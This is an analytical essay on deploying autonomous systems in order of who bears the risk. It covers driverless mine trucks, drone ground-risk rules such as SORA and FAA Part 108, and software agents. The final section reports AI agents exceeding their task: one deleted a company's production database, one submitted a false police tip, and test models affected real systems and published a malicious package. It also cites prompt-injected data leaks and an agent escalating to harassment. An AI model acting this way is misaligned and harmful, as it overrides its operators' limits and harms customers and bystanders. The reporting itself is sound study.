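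The study's figures are also inconsistent. It gives an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole period and both kinds of truck, but the highest rate in any single year was 858, and an average cannot be higher than every number in it. Either some of the hours or incidents are wrong, or the two calculations used different data. Both the 11% and the 91% are doubtful until someone explains the discrepancy.

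AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports that Brandon Craig, who ran BHP's Western Australian iron ore business, told investors that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's non-autonomous mines. This figure counts only collisions, and it compares Jimblebar with other mines, whose roads and traffic may be different. It and the 11% could both be right, because trucks drifting out of their lanes made up 44% of the driverless incidents in the Pascoe study, and a truck can drift without hitting anything. Rio Tinto has reported a roughly tenfold difference in collision near misses between its autonomous and manual sites. Both companies were speaking in favour of systems they had paid for, though both reported better results at autonomous sites.

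### Fewer injuries, and a different group at risk

The study's incident counts are more useful than its rates. The first three rows below sort incidents by type and the last three by hazard, so the two groups overlap.

| | Driven trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Truck driver or technician injured | 136 | 3 |
| Truck failed to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
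| Clean-up machine, such as a bulldozer, nearby | 3 | 66 |
| Road-maintenance machine nearby | 5 | 22 |
| Light vehicle nearby | 15 | 5 |

Drivers hurt their backs, necks and shoulders when excavators dropped heavy loads into the truck's tray, or after long hours on rough roads. All three injuries involving driverless trucks were to people attending to the trucks. One strained a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, one was hurt when a truck braked suddenly during a test, and one touched a spinning laser sensor that looked still. The study's averages imply that driverless trucks operated for about 500,000 hours, which would have produced about 116 injuries at the driven trucks' rate. The estimate of hours may be wrong, but the error would have to be very large to explain the difference. A more serious concern is that the count of three may be too low, since an injury to someone in another vehicle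 might have been filed as a collision.

Truck driving also kills miners. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul-truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. In the United States, haul trucks were involved in nearly a quarter of mining deaths in 2017 and 2018, according to NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes a driver who died in August 2018 after losing control of a fully loaded truck on a long downhill ramp and crashing into an earth bank. A driverless truck might still have crashed, but nobody would have been in the cab.

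The remaining danger in the table is around bulldozers and other clean-up machines, where incidents rose from 3 to 66. At a loading point, the control system can switch a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and trucks routed into the area being cleared surprised bulldozer operators who weren't watching their screens. Part of the increase is probably due to recording, because a driverless truck that brakes for a bulldozer leaves a record, whereas a driver who steered around one may have reported nothing. The counts therefore don't show that bulldozer operators were 20 times more likely to be hurt, and the study gives no injury rate for them before or after automation.

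Truck drivers gained the most safety, but they no longer work in the pit, so the consent that matters now is that of the workers who still do.

### What goes wrong around the trucks

Western Australia's mines regulator publishes short summaries of incidents to help other mines learn from them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed the 53 that involved autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of these, the most common kind, a manned vehicle entered a truck's assigned path and made it brake, and in seven of the 18 the vehicles collided. In another ten, trucks lost traction on wet roads. Rain was also involved in two collisions between driverless trucks. The summaries describe how failures happen, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many hours the trucks operated.

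WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains the causes of one of the seven collisions, which happened during a night shift in August 2014. The control room directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection was in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, and nobody had told the drivers what it was for. The driver of an oncoming water cart had a screen that could display the truck's path, but wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going and tried to swerve only after realising it was turning. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and detected the cart too late to stop. The water cart's driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

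The incident resulted more from a failure to tell people about a change than from a failure of the truck. The regulator found fault with the mine's procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the system. Several later near misses also involved the screens. One driver misread a truck's position on the map, another was still zooming out to find a truck's path when the truck turned towards him, and a third was looking down at a screen mounted between the front seats.

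In December 2019 a safety feature stopped two driverless trucks at a mine, and two operators were nearly hurt as a result. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how the trucks stopped when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. The mine sent the operators to board the trucks and drive them away. Staff thought that no driverless truck in the area could restart by itself, and they began switching off the manned vehicles that had lost their connection.

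The two trucks had stopped because vehicles near them had lost communication, not because they had lost their own. The control system was keeping a protective bubble around each of those vehicles, and when staff switched off the last one, its bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command as the operators were moving to board. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

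The trucks had been in "exception" mode, a temporary halt, but were safe to approach only when "suspended". Lights on each truck showed which mode it was in, but the operators didn't notice them. The regulator also found that people on site didn't clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode, and that earlier communication faults may have made the operators less wary.

Workers can also come to trust the trucks too much. In January 2018 a truck turning at an intersection braked to a stop for an oncoming light vehicle that should have given way. The light vehicle's driver carried on less than 10 metres in front of the truck and didn't report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably saw the truck and was counting on it to stop. Seeing a truck brake correctly many times teaches workers little about how it behaves in mud, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues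 point out that the same manoeuvre on a wet road could plausibly kill someone.

A manned machine can be in danger even when standing still. Mining Monthly reported that an excavator operator at BHP Mitsubishi Alliance's Goonyella coal mine in Queensland lowered the bucket and left the cab after communications failed. Communications came back as the operator was returning, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator.

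There appears to be no publicly confirmed case, in any country, of an autonomous haul truck killing someone. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the trucks are safer than those with drivers. When haul trucks had drivers, Western Australia had a fatal incident involving one about once every two and a half years, so a few hundred driverless trucks could go several years without one even if they were just as dangerous. It can also be hard to say what caused an accident. At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, a truck moved while an electrician was working on it and crushed an empty vehicle parked alongside. According to AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*, the autonomous system is believed not to have been responsible. If someone in that vehicle had been killed, people would probably still disagree about whether to count the death as one caused by an autonomous truck.

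### Who agreed to the trucks

The Western Australian code describes automating a mine as a commercial decision, based on expected gains in productivity, efficiency and safety. The company makes that decision and receives much of the benefit. Craig said haulage costs for BHP's autonomous fleet were 20% below the average for its Western Australian iron ore mines.

Workers have a right to be heard, but the company does not need their approval. The code says that mine operators "should" consult workers about introducing autonomous equipment and about its hazards, which is a recommendation. It also says that they "must" have a system to consult, retrain and reassess affected staff when working methods or equipment change, which is a legal requirement. The company also has to show the regulator, in a formal plan, that it can manage the change safely.

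Mine workers still come much closer to the usual conditions for consent (information, a real alternative and a way to withdraw) than a pedestrian on a street where a company is testing a driverless car. Their employer knows who they are and can train them before they go near a truck. They have signed contracts, and mine work in remote Western Australia pays well by national standards. Australian law lets them stop work if they reasonably fear a serious and immediate danger. Many also have a union, which can take up complaints that an individual might be afraid to make. The mining union said it was "very concerned" about the Goonyella collision, while the couple in Chandler whose son was nearly hit by a test car had no similar organization to speak for them.

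The workers also get something in return for the risk. If trucks with drivers injured 136 people and driverless trucks injured three, many workers might well have chosen the driverless system had anyone asked them. Hansson holds that people may be exposed to risk as part of a fair exchange, and on that view this benefit counts in the mine's favour whether or not the workers signed anything.

Whether workers have consented depends partly on when they joined. Someone who joins a mine that already uses driverless trucks knows roughly what the job involves. Someone who took a job at Jimblebar when people drove the trucks, and was still there in 2018, had agreed to work in a different kind of place. They could accept the change or leave. Leaving is a weak way to withdraw consent when it means losing their income, and it gets weaker if other employers are automating too. In 2022 BHP planned to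 automate about 85% of its ore haulage in Western Australia within four years.

Pay may not show that workers have consented either. A high wage can compensate people for a danger they know about, but mine wages also cover the heat, long shifts and time away from home. Unless pay rises when a mine automates, or workers can move to a job away from the trucks for the same money, it's hard to say that anyone has been paid for this particular risk.

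A further problem is that some of the workers in these incidents did not have the information that mattered. The driver of the water cart had agreed to work around driverless trucks, but not to share the road with a truck turning at an unmarked intersection. The driver's consent was conditional on the mine telling people where the trucks would go, and the mine didn't do so. Workers can accept the risks of a job without consenting to each particular mistake, as people who work among trucks with human drivers accept that a colleague's attention may lapse. But nobody plans such a lapse, whereas the company had released this turning loop for use and had every opportunity to tell the drivers.

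The right to refuse unsafe work has a similar weakness, because it protects people only from dangers they can recognise. The two operators who walked up to the stopped trucks had no reason to refuse, because they misunderstood what the trucks were doing. The more reliably the trucks behave on ordinary days, the less likely workers are to see a reason to refuse. Training can help, but the 2015 code had already listed communications failures, and approaching equipment that has failed, among the risks to plan for. Four years later, people on site still didn't clearly understand which mode made a truck safe to board.

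The trucks can't hit control-room staff, but their jobs have changed as well. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a study of several control rooms in which controllers who had also worked with driven trucks expected automation to make their work easier but found that it made it harder. It was not uncommon for a controller to go up to six hours without a break. An overloaded controller who misses a report of a wet ramp endangers a grader driver who had no say in how many people the company put on the shift.

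Interviews would be better evidence of consent than contracts or incident records. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023) reports interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about how their roles had changed, what work was left to them and how they had adapted to the system. But the interviews exclude anyone who had left because of the trucks, and those people's views would test the premise hardest.

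The premise of consent therefore holds for mine owners and, less securely, for workers who chose a mine that was already automated and were properly trained. It is weakest for workers whose mine was automated after they started there. Mines are still a reasonable place to start, largely because driverless trucks seem to have spared many workers from injury, and only partly because the workers agreed to them. The safety argument is separate from consent, and it depends on nobody being left worse off.

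The code does ask for autonomous mining to be at least as safe as conventional mining. This argument requires a mine to meet that standard for each group of workers, since a site-wide figure could hide an increase in risk for some of them. Suppose 25 truck drivers each face 4 units of risk a year and ten other people in the pit each face 2, for a total of 120. The mine automates its trucks, the drivers leave the pit, and the risk to each of the other ten doubles to 4. The total is now 40, so the company can truthfully report that it has cut total risk by two-thirds, even though everyone still working in the pit faces twice the risk they did before.

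## Drones: measuring the risk to people not involved

A drone company cannot list the people it flies over the way a mine can list everyone who comes through its gate, so aviation regulators estimate how many people will be underneath and how likely a falling drone is to kill one of them. Their methods test the third premise of operator-first ordering, that someone can measure outsiders' exposure before an agent starts work. The rules cover both piloted drones and delivery drones that follow a programmed route by themselves, since either kind can fall on someone.

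### Who counts as uninvolved

Under European Union rules, people count as involved in a drone flight only if they have explicitly agreed to take part, have received safety instructions, and are free to watch the drone and get out of its way. According to *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?* (2020) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a notice printed on a ticket is not enough, because the operator needs each person's consent. The driver of a car under a drone is also uninvolved, because the drone could distract the driver and cause a crash without touching the car.

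This test is stricter than any mine applies. A bulldozer operator who has signed a contract and completed the training would still count as uninvolved while clearing rock, because nobody can watch the sky at the same time. Besides bystanders, the legal category therefore includes a farmhand working under a spraying drone and a customer who has ordered a parcel but isn't watching for it.

People involved in a drone operation accept the risk by informed consent, while a numerical limit on risk protects everyone else. US law makes the same distinction between passengers and the public for space launches.

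### How SORA works

Europe sets that limit with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. It applies to flights that are too risky for the basic rules on small drones but don't need the full certification of a manned aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote SORA, and EASA adopted the current version in September 2025. Britain has its own edition.

The target level of safety is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. Collisions with manned aircraft have separate targets. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* explains that drones should endanger third parties no more than manned aviation does, because society already accepts that level of risk. Like Chauncey Starr's 1969 study, this reasoning assumes that if people have put up with a risk, they accept it.

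An operator begins by mapping where the drone will fly, how far it might stray, and a buffer on the ground where it should come down if control is lost. The most crowded part of that area, together with the drone's size and top speed, gives a ground risk class. These are some of the values in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025):

| People per square kilometre | Drone up to 1 m across | Up to 3 m | Up to 8 m |
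|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 (desert, large farms) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 (houses on large plots) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 (suburbs) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 (city centres) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 (crowds) | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

A controlled ground area is one that only involved people can enter. The operator is responsible for keeping everyone else out, and the authority may ask the operator how it will do so.

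The scale is roughly logarithmic. Each tenfold rise in population density or in the area a crash would sweep raises the class by one. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) put that area at 6.5 square metres for drones up to one metre across, 65 for those up to three metres, and 650 for those up to eight. The area is larger than the drone because a winged aircraft glides in at an angle and then slides.

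The operator can then lower the class in several ways. Having most of the people below under roofs lowers it by one or two points, as does limiting where and when the drone flies. Using observers on the ground lowers it by one. A parachute, or anything else that softens the impact, lowers it by one or two. The final ground class and the risk of meeting a manned aircraft determine an assurance level from I to VI, which sets how much evidence of safety the operator has to produce.

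A delivery drone two metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, starts in class 6 over a suburb where manned aircraft are rare. That puts it at level V, so EASA would have to certify the design. If the operator fits a suitable parachute and can show that most people below are under roofs the drone could not break through, the class falls to 4 and the level to III. The national authority may then accept the designer's statement that the drone complies. Over a large farm in similar airspace, the same drone starts in class 3, at level II, even without a parachute.

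Each point represents about a 90% reduction in risk, so the roofs and the parachute together have to reduce the risk of the suburban flight about a hundredfold. But at the lowest level of assurance, the operator declares that a mitigation works, and the authority can accept this without asking for proof.

SORA also covers people outside the buffer. The operator estimates how far a runaway drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, which is 5.4 kilometres in this example, and needs stronger safeguards against a flyaway if the surrounding area within that distance is crowded. These safeguards, known in SORA as "containment", only keep the drone within its boundary and don't protect a stranger who is inside the boundary when it falls.

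Many of those the method governs helped write it. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) lists contributors from Wing, Zipline, Amazon Prime Air, Manna and DJI alongside regulators from dozens of countries. It also lists federations of pilots and air traffic controllers, but no residents' group. The companies know most about how drones fail, so a method written without them would probably have been worse. Still, Maheshwari and Nyholm's complaint about power applies here, because the people under the drones had little say in what counts as safe enough.

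### The American rules

US rules ban flying a small drone over a person unless the person is directly participating in the flight, the person is under a roof or in a stationary vehicle that gives reasonable protection, or the flight fits one of four categories (text reproduced by Rupprecht Law, a US aviation law practice). FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) bases the first three categories on the injury a drone would cause and the fourth on an airworthiness certificate. Category 1 covers drones under 250 grams. Categories 2 and 3 limit impact energy to 11 and 25 foot-pounds (about 15 and 34 joules). All three require protection against cuts from the blades.

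The first three categories are therefore based on how badly a drone would hurt someone, whereas SORA assesses how likely it is to kill anyone at all. The rules on consent also differ, since a Category 3 drone may fly over people at a closed site if they have been notified, which is close to the printed warning that the EU rejects.

Parcel drones have to fly well beyond the pilot's sight, and US companies have done this under individual exemptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace them. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes two kinds of approval under the proposal, permits for lower-risk work and certificates for larger or riskier operations. Permits would cover delivery drones up to 55 pounds and farm drones up to 1,320 pounds, with limits on fleet size and on the density of people below.

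The proposal also sorts areas into five categories by population density, with stricter rules for denser ones. According to the Cessna 120-140 Association, a club for aircraft owners, the densest category covers anywhere within half a mile of a map cell holding at least 2,500 people.

*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the rule was still not final. A White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. Deliveries under the rule may not begin until a year or two after it is issued.

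Much of the dispute is about the risk to people in the air. Away from airports, busy airspace and the densest areas, the proposal would make a manned aircraft give way to a drone unless the aircraft broadcasts its position electronically. Crop-dusting pilots fly low over empty land, where drones look safest because nobody is below. Their trade body, the National Agricultural Aviation Association, objected in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The FAA reopened comments on this point in January 2026.

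### The arithmetic of a falling drone

A simple formula underlies the ground-risk side of these rules. If everyone the drone strikes dies, then:

expected deaths per flight hour = failures per hour × area struck × people per unit of area

Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 flight hours, strikes an area of 10 square metres, and flies over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre. Ten square metres is one hundred-thousandth of a square kilometre, so each crash kills 0.01 people on average, and the expected toll is one death per million flight hours, which is SORA's limit. Over farmland with one person per square kilometre, the same drone would cause one death per billion flight hours.

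A regulator can estimate the density from a map and the area from the drone's design before the first flight, but the failure rate is much harder to know. An operator needs about 30,000 flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a drone fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If the drone actually failed ten times that often, those 30,000 hours would produce about 30 crashes, which would kill 0.3 people on average over the town and 0.0003 over the farmland.

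This is the best quantitative argument for starting over empty land, since the company can discover with almost no risk to strangers that its drone is unreliable. But it assumes that the drone fails as often over empty land as over a town. A wheat field has no cranes and few overhead wires, so a flight record from there could miss the failures that matter most in a town.

The formula also leaves things out, and they don't all push the answer the same way.

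In a crowd of 50,000 people per square kilometre, the density at which SORA starts to treat people as an assembly, each crash in the example would kill an average of 0.5 people instead of 0.01. Population maps can miss crowds, and EASA warns that maps built from census data may show shops, factories and parks as empty because nobody lives there.

If nine out of ten people are under roofs the drone can't penetrate, the town's estimated death rate falls to one per ten million hours. Assuming that everyone struck dies also makes the estimate cautious, but counting only deaths leaves out injuries that victims survive, such as a lost eye or a broken skull.

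Estimates of the area struck can be too high or too low. One commenter in an EASA consultation pointed out that a drone that flies into the ground under power, at a shallow angle, could sweep a far larger area than one that drops vertically, and EASA partly accepted the comment. More detailed models replace the single average with separate calculations. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* covers four ways a flight can end and computes the risk at each point along the route, so that a planner can move the route away from the stretch with the highest risk.

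The formula doesn't distinguish between independent failures and shared faults. If 1,000 drones are flying over the example town and each fails independently once in 10,000 hours, one falls about every ten hours. If a single software fault brings them all down together once in 10,000 hours, the expected number of deaths is the same, but about ten people die at once. For drones that fly together, as in light shows, EASA recommends checking for faults that could affect them all.

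In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in the rain at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB records, false readings from the laser altitude sensors caused the software to register each drone as landed and cut its motors at around 200 feet. Nobody was hurt, and Amazon bore the loss, which is the aim of operator-first ordering. But Amazon had begun delivering parcels with the same model near Phoenix the month before, so the public was exposed to the risk before testing revealed the problem. Amazon then paused deliveries while it changed the system.

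### Farms, factories and front gardens

The next table applies the formula to three uses, all with a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours. The densities are invented. The inspection site has 20 people working outdoors on a tenth of a square kilometre who are too busy to watch the drone.

| Use | Area struck | People per square kilometre | Deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying a large farm | 65 m² | 1 | 0.0065 |
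| Inspecting an industrial site | 6.5 m² | 200 | 0.13 |
| Delivering parcels in a town | 10 m² | 1,000 | 1 |

The spraying drone is the largest of the three but by far the least dangerous to people on the ground. The inspection drone falls between the spraying and delivery drones, although its operator can bring the risk close to zero by clearing the area first, whereas a parcel company can't clear a street.

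SORA leaves out some of the harm that spraying and inspection drones can do. It excludes long-term harm such as toxic emissions, so the assessment would not count pesticide that drifts onto a neighbour's land. It also leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate study, although a drone that hits a valve at a chemical plant might endanger a whole district without directly killing anyone. The formula would give a score of zero to a September 2022 crash in which a Wing delivery drone came down on power lines in Browns Plains, a suburb south of Brisbane, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity.

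Parcel delivery also involves many flights. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026), a review of US drone delivery, covers up to 1,150 deliveries a day from a single hub, and one operator has already proposed 1,000. If each flight lasts 20 minutes, a hub at the upper figure would log about 140,000 flight hours a year. A fleet that only just met SORA's target would kill someone roughly every seven years at one such hub, and about 14 people a year across a hundred. The target limits the rate of deaths per flight hour but not the total number of deaths, and the cap on public risk from space launches has the same gap.

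A target of one death per million flight hours would also allow drone delivery to be deadlier than driving to a shop. At that rate, 20-minute flights would cause 0.33 expected deaths per million deliveries. US traffic kills about one person per 90 million miles, so six-mile car trips to a shop cause about 0.07 deaths per million trips, including deaths of people in the cars. A drone with a parachute, flying over people who are mostly indoors, may be far safer than the target requires, but a regulator can't assume that.

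The industry's record is encouraging but too short to show whether drone flights meet the target. Zipline, which has one of the longest records in drone delivery, said in January 2026 that it had made more than two million deliveries and flown about 125 million miles without a serious injury. At roughly 60 miles an hour, that is about two million flight hours. Even with no deaths in that time, the true death rate could be as high as 1.4 per million flight hours at the usual 95% confidence level. Many of those miles were also over thinly populated country, where a falling drone is less likely to hit someone.

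Investigators have so far dealt mostly with damaged drones. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones, flying one behind the other, hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and the NTSB opened an investigation. The crashes were hardly independent, since both drones met the same obstacle on the same route. In December 2024, drones collided and fell at a crowded holiday light show in Orlando, and one badly injured a seven-year-old boy. The NTSB's preliminary findings described errors in aligning the show before take-off. These were not delivery drones, but the accident combined the two conditions that the simple formula handles worst: a crowd, and one mistake that affected many aircraft.

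### Did the industry start over empty land?

Drones were deployed partly in order of who bears the cost of failure. Japanese farmers were spraying rice from unmanned helicopters by the early 1990s, long before drones delivered parcels. DJI, the largest drone maker, estimated that about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use at the end of 2024. Zipline moved from rural Rwanda to American suburbs. Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company, ran a trial on rural properties in Australia before moving to Bonython, a suburb of Canberra, in 2018. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency's policy since 2012 as a "phased, incremental approach". *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency's next trials will take drones to airports, into controlled airspace and across borders.

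The companies had other reasons for choosing where to fly, though. Zipline flew in Rwanda because hospitals there needed blood and the government wanted the service. Parcel companies want to serve suburbs, where drones can lower packages into customers' gardens, and the FAA expects most deliveries to go to homes. Cheap camera drones never followed the sequence, because people flew them wherever they lived.

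Spraying drones and parcel drones mostly came from different companies, and a good record in one use doesn't automatically count in another. EASA, for example, holds that an operator applying to make riskier flights can't automatically take credit for safety data from the many drones flying under its basic rules.

SORA doesn't require operators to start on farms. A company with enough evidence could make its first commercial flight over a city. But operators have less to prove over empty land, so it is easier to start there, and this has nudged the industry into roughly the order the proposal recommends. A fixed sequence would be simpler to enforce, but it would also delay safe drones that had never been used on farms.

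### Noise, cameras and weapons

Drones disturb bystanders even when nothing fails. Crashes are rare, but every successful delivery exposes people who didn't order it to noise, and more reliable drones will probably make more flights and therefore more noise.

The FAA concluded that delivery noise would not be significant as long as operators keep hubs far enough from homes and other sensitive places. It judged this mainly by the average sound level over a day. By that measure, drones making 1,150 deliveries a day could fly over the same spot on the way out and back before the impact might count as significant. Over 16 hours, that is one drone every 25 seconds. The FAA calls such a concentration "highly unlikely", and flight-planning software spreads the routes out, but few people living under that many flights would consider the noise insignificant. Residents have objected to much less. In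 Bonython they organised against Wing's trial, and in 2024 the mayor of College Station, Texas, wrote to the FAA opposing Amazon's plan to increase its flights there from 200 to 469 a day.

Noise can be measured, but there is no agreed unit for filming. SORA leaves privacy out, though it notes that authorities may consider it separately. Delivery drones use cameras to navigate and check the drop point, and neighbours cannot know what a passing drone has recorded or who will keep the recording. Even the basic facts can be disputed. In 2015 a man in Hillview, Kentucky, used a shotgun to shoot down a hobbyist's drone that he said was hovering over his daughter in the garden. The drone's owner said it was only passing, about 200 feet up. A judge dismissed the charges against the man who fired. The third premise holds reasonably well for deaths from falling drones, to within a factor of ten or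 so, but hardly at all for the risk of being watched.

Armed drones reverse operator-first ordering, because they protect the operator by moving the danger to other people. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that this protection is a reason to use them, since a state should not expose its soldiers to risks that it could avoid without fighting less effectively. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in 2002 that soldiers' licence to kill one another depends on both sides facing danger, and that it weakens when one side faces none. Neither argument depends on whether people near the target accept the risk. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, aimed at a suspected bomber, killed ten civilians, seven of them children, while the crew was in no danger. People had approved the strike, so the drone was not an autonomous agent, but a drone that chose its own targets would divide the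 risk in the same way. Such a weapon would come last in an order of deployment based on harm to people who never agreed to the risk, even if it protected many soldiers.

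## Software agents: does the harm stay with the user?

A falling drone can hurt only the people near where it lands, so a regulator can estimate in advance how many people are at risk. When a program runs commands on a company's servers, the damage it can do depends on which accounts it can use, whose data those accounts hold and which outside systems it can reach, rather than on physical location.

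Even so, this kind of agent looks like the best candidate for operator-first ordering. The company chose the agent and controls the servers, which have no bystanders nearby. The fourth premise, containment, requires the harm to stay with those who agreed to the risk, as it did when Google's Antigravity agent wiped its user's drive partition. Several failures in 2026 left enough of a public record to trace who else was harmed.

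### PocketOS and its customers

PocketOS makes software that small rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

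Crane wrote his account the next day, before the data came back. At that point, the newest backup he could restore was three months old. That Saturday morning, renters were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings by hand from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

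PocketOS was the operator here, and the rental firms were its customers. The renters were bystanders, because they dealt with the rental firms and had probably never heard of PocketOS. Crane describes the firms as "people who had no idea any of it was possible".

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team did so within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. Most of the disruption therefore came from waiting for the repair, although Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion. A renter at the counter depended on the rental firm, which depended on PocketOS, which depended on Railway to fix the problem.

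Crane and Railway disagree about why a single command could do so much damage. Crane wrote that every Railway access token, a digital key that lets software act on an account, gave full control, and that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Each side had an interest in blaming the other, but they agree that the token allowed more than the work required and that the data was recovered.

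Although the records were recovered, PocketOS lost a weekend and the rental firms spent a Saturday on emergency work. Crane contacted lawyers. There is no record of how long renters waited or whether any went home without a car. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation for the rental firms or the renters.

Two public registers also count the customers among those harmed. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes the event as an incident because it harmed the company and its customers. The AI Incident Database notes both the disruption to the car rental firms and the recovery. Both entries appear to draw on the published accounts, so they support the judgement about who was harmed but add no new evidence of how severe the harm was.

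Crane's own consent was not well informed either. He told ABC News he had thought he was protected. He also said he would keep using AI every day, so he has now accepted the risk knowing more about it. The rental firms had no part in either decision. They can switch suppliers, but Crane says some of them cannot operate without his software.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

PocketOS used its agent on its own systems, but in July 2026 Anthropic had a model working on other people's websites. It asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open homicide cases. On 18 July the model filled in the form there, indicating it might have information about a murder listed on the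 site.

The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action. The company judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Some involved federal, state and local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency.

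The direct harm in Philadelphia was probably a few lost hours of police time, but it could have been much worse. A detective might have followed up the tip instead of a real one, or had to tell a victim's family that a new lead was false. Had the tip named someone, the police might have questioned an innocent person. An estimate of expected harm has to include these outcomes even though none of them happened. Almost all of that harm would have fallen on people who had no dealings with Anthropic, so the bystander share was close to 100%, even though the company was only running an internal exercise.

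Harm also reached outsiders when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so the rate of about one in five can't be applied to an agent that sorts invoices. But the people running the test were specialists in dangerous capabilities, and they still didn't keep the harm inside the exercise.

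None of these cases gives a failure rate for ordinary use, and neither does Wang and colleagues' collection of reported incidents.

### Four ways harm escapes

Harm can spread beyond the operator through customers' data, messages and requests to other people's systems, shared code, and many companies' reliance on the same model.

Most companies keep other people's data on their own servers, so an agent that acts only on those servers can still harm outsiders. The severity depends partly on whether the data exists anywhere else. Crane could rebuild some of PocketOS's bookings by hand because they had left traces in payment systems and inboxes. An agent reportedly also erased a season of a Swedish television show in October 2026. Footage leaves no such traces, and if a producer has no second copy, the loss also affects the people who worked on the show and the audience waiting for it.

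Data can also leak, which is harder to put right. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads a hostile instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. The company still has its records, but a backup doesn't help the people whose details were leaked.

Harm from messages and requests falls directly on outsiders, as in Philadelphia, sometimes while the agent is succeeding by the operator's own measure. In another of Chocron and colleagues' examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well and escalates until they amount to harassment. The company's figures improve, so nobody there has a reason to investigate. The usual argument for leaving safety to the operator, that it notices failures because they cost it money, does not apply here because the harassment brings in money.

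Shared code spreads harm more widely. Programmers build on packages that strangers publish in public registries, and many systems install updates automatically. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, during a security test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

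That was an unusual test, run without the safeguards in released products. An ordinary bug from a coding agent could spread the same way and might attract less attention, because it wouldn't look like an attack. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that reverting a file doesn't retract a release. Even withdrawing the package doesn't remove the copies other people have already installed.

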